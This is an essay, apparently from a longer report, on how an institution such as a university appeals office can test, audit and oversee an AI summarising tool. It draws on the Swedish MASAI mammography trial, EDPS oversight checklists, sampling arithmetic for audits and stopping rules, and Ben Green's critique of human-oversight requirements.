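A new version of an AI system needs a new test even if it is better overall. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a system that reads breast screening mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. But for cancers found between screening rounds, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the improvement did not extend to the cases that people had missed. A new chatbot could likewise write clearer summaries and still leave out the email on page 63.

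The office can reuse its officers' lists of facts to test each new version, so later tests take much less work. The office should add some fresh files each time, because staff will have adjusted the prompt until it worked on the old ones.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's MASAI trial is a good model for testing AI before delegating judgement to it. Much of its design carries over to appeals, although its accuracy figures don't, because its AI read images and was not a chatbot.

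According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Lund University explains that in the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

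*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how the researchers checked the results in stages. After the first 80,033 women, they checked whether reading with AI support found fewer cancers than standard reading. It found more, 6.1 per 1,000 women compared with 5.1, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Among all the women, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final report, covers cancers that appeared between screening rounds, because a higher detection rate did not show how many cancers each method had missed. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The plausible effect of AI support ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show a reduction, but it made a large increase unlikely.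 AI support did not increase false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

An appeals office could copy the random assignment, the early safety check and the search for errors that surface later. For a year after the test on closed files, it could give officers summaries in a randomly chosen half of new appeals. But with 600 appeals in each half, even a doubling of wrong decisions from 2% to 4% would be barely distinguishable from chance, and somebody would have to reread all 1,200 files to count the wrong decisions. Several universities would do better to run one trial together.

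The reduction in work would be harder to copy. Sweden had two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, most needed only one, but a person still read every mammogram. Most appeals offices presumably have only one officer read each file, so they have no second reading to cut.

Another country could not simply adopt Sweden's results either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average accuracy of such systems at 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but gives a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new programme. It concludes that each programme must test the AI locally.

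### Reviewing each case

Once the tool is in use, the officer is the last person who can catch a bad summary before it affects the student. How much the officer catches depends partly on what the officer reads. Suppose a full file takes three hours:

| What the officer reads | Minutes per appeal | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file, without AI | 180 | 3,600 |
| Only the summary | 15 | 300 |
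| The summary and every page it cites | 75 | 1,500 |
| The whole file, then the summary | 190 | 3,800 |

Checking the cited pages catches false statements and saves 2,100 hours, but it will miss the email on page 63 if the summary doesn't cite it. Reading the whole file catches more omissions but takes 200 hours longer than working without AI. That could still be worth doing for the sake of accuracy, since the chatbot might find something the officer had missed.

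Testing also uses up some of the 2,100 hours saved. Reading 300 old files for the first test takes 900 hours, and rereading a tenth of the year's appeals takes another 360, which leaves 840. If the office read 300 fresh files for each of two new versions in a year, testing and rereading would take 2,160 hours, more than the 2,100 saved.

Some guidance suggests that people review only low-confidence outputs. Yorke tried a rule that flagged any label with a confidence score below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, it flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the questions, which would be between 11 and 492 files out of 1,200 appeals. In some set-ups the score may not have measured confidence in the final label, which is a reason to check that labels with low scores are more often wrong.

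The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for at least two people to independently review high-stakes decisions, such as those in disciplinary proceedings. For an appeal, both officers would have to read the file, because if they read only the same summary, they would both miss any email it left out.

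### Auditing a sample

An audit catches errors that officers have accepted. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of the share of decision logs to examine. For the appeals office, that means 120 files a year, and someone reads each one in full without first seeing the summary.

If 12 summaries a year contain a serious error, a random sample of 120 has about a 72% chance of including at least one. On average it will include only one or two, so it doesn't directly help most of the affected students. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns that an audit usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect.

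The office can improve its chances of finding an error by checking the decisions where errors do most harm. If it dismisses 800 of the 1,200 appeals and all 12 errors are among those dismissals, a sample drawn only from them has about an 86% chance of including at least one error. The office should still check some successful appeals, as the EDPS recommends, or it won't notice if the chatbot is inventing evidence in students' favour.

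### Telling the student and offering a fresh decision

Before deciding, the office could send the student the AI summary and give her a week to say what it leaves out. She knows that she emailed the department in March, and she has more reason than anyone to check that the summary mentions it. This would catch omissions that an officer could otherwise find only by reading ninety pages. Most notices only tell people that an institution has used AI, which does little to correct a summary. Sending the summary works less well for students who are too ill to reply or don't realise which fact matters.

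After a dismissal, the student needs a way to get a fresh decision from an officer who has seen neither the summary nor the first decision. This can correct errors that everyone else missed, but only for students who ask. If 12 students wrongly lose their appeals and a quarter of them ask for a new decision, the other nine are left with the wrong result. The surge in rescoring requests in Texas suggests that publicity greatly affects how many people ask.

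### Reporting incidents and stopping

An officer who notices a missing letter will probably correct the summary and move on, but if six officers report the same omission, the office may discover that the software can't read a certain kind of scan. Incident reports can't reveal errors that nobody notices, and staff may not report a fault if they expect to be blamed. The EDPS checklist asks for an investigation of causes after a failure, and for operators to be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

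Managers can undermine staff's authority to override a system. The EDPS describes a Polish job centre system that sorted unemployed people into three categories. The rules let advisers override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, staff targets put the number of notices issued ahead of accuracy.

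The office should set its stopping rule before the launch. It might pause the tool if the yearly audit of 120 files finds four or more serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, the office would pause the tool needlessly in about 3% of years. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance of a pause would be about 85%, but by then about 60 students could have had a bad summary. Some events, such as a confidentiality breach or a change to an untested model, should therefore stop the tool immediately.

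Stopping also takes staff, because an office that has cut its officers' hours from 3,600 to 1,500 can't immediately go back to reading every file. Its managers will also have a strong reason to call each new error an exception.

### What official guidance asks for

The EDPS gives the most detailed advice on reviewers. Its checklist covers workload limits, planted errors, tests of how well staff decide without the system, and reviews of oversight whenever the system changes. The EDPS also warns that an institution should not launch a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. But institutions use the checklist to assess themselves, and they don't have to pass it.

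British guidance covers more of the testing. Yorke compared 19 British and 18 EU documents and found that both sets call for testing before use, monitoring afterwards and human review where the stakes are high. The British documents recommend running the same prompt several times and checking whether override mechanisms work. They mostly let each institution set its own pass mark. In one framework's example, a system passes only if reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That standard could allow well over 200 unacceptable summaries a year in the appeals office.

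In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they can't meet its minimum practices, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. Australia's revised federal policy, which took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to name an owner for each AI use within its scope and to assess the likely impact, but neither country's policy binds universities.

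University regulators have said much less about casework. In England, the Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) deals mainly with teaching and assessment. It advises universities to check the quality of AI-supported teaching materials and feedback and to tell students where they used AI. Australia's regulator has also concentrated on assessment. A university that wants to use AI for appeals therefore has to borrow from guidance written for government.

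Audits suggest that public bodies often fail to complete even the paperwork for overseeing AI. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that central government organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 AI systems they reported. In February 2025, Australia's national auditor found that the tax office had no completed data ethics assessment for 74% of the AI models it was running. British departments have to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but a parliamentary committee found that only 33 had appeared by January 2025. These audits came too early to judge the newest rules and mostly examined documents.

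It is hard to audit whether reviewers catch errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that requirements for human oversight are difficult to turn into testable criteria. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether the officers were checking the recommendations.

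### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do the checking the policies expect of them. Because the policies assume that people can, he argued, they make it acceptable to use tools that an institution should have rejected.

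At the university, for example, the appeals board might refuse to let a chatbot with a known error rate dismiss appeals, then agree once the office promises that an officer will review every case. If the officers catch few errors, the tool is in use because of a safeguard that doesn't work. When a student complains, the university can blame the officer who signed.

Green proposes that institutions justify an algorithm before adopting it, by showing that it is suitable for the decision and producing evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the algorithm would need democratic approval.

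Some experimental evidence supports Green. *READY or Not* cites a 2024 analysis of 106 studies, in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the analysis also found that the combination usually did better than people alone. An office that now relies on officers could therefore gain from the tool, even if the officers would add little to a better system. Green could reply that the office should then justify the tool by its measured accuracy and stop presenting the officer as the safeguard.

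In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in an American child protection agency, where teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For some families, the team could see a score, similar to Allegheny County's, that predicted the risk of a child's removal to foster care. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21% in that group, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The workers did not simply follow the score, and the researchers estimate that they did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the finding on injuries because the algorithm decided no cases alone.

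The trial shows that human oversight can work, but its conditions were unusually good. The teams had about five members, discussed each case and, like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, had information that the algorithm lacked. An appeals officer who works alone from a summary has no colleagues to discuss the case with and no such extra information.

Johann Laux, whose proposal the EDPS describes, wants institutions designed on the expectation that overseers will fail. His principles of "institutionalised distrust" include written justification for using a system, limited terms for overseers, collective decisions, publication of test results, and a right to challenge the outcome in court. Green's remedy is similar, but both depend on the approving body asking for evidence. Texas A&M's regents promised a course audit before anybody knew how well the AI tool worked, so a governing board's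 approval can legitimise an untested tool as easily as an officer's signature can.

The EDPS suggests the simpler safeguard of treating a system as if it made decisions alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The appeals board could apply this by asking whether it would accept up to 12 bad summaries a year if officers caught none of them. That test would rule out some useful tools, perhaps including the child protection score, which seems to have worked because people combined it with what they already knew. An office that claims the same benefit for its summaries would have to show it in a trial.
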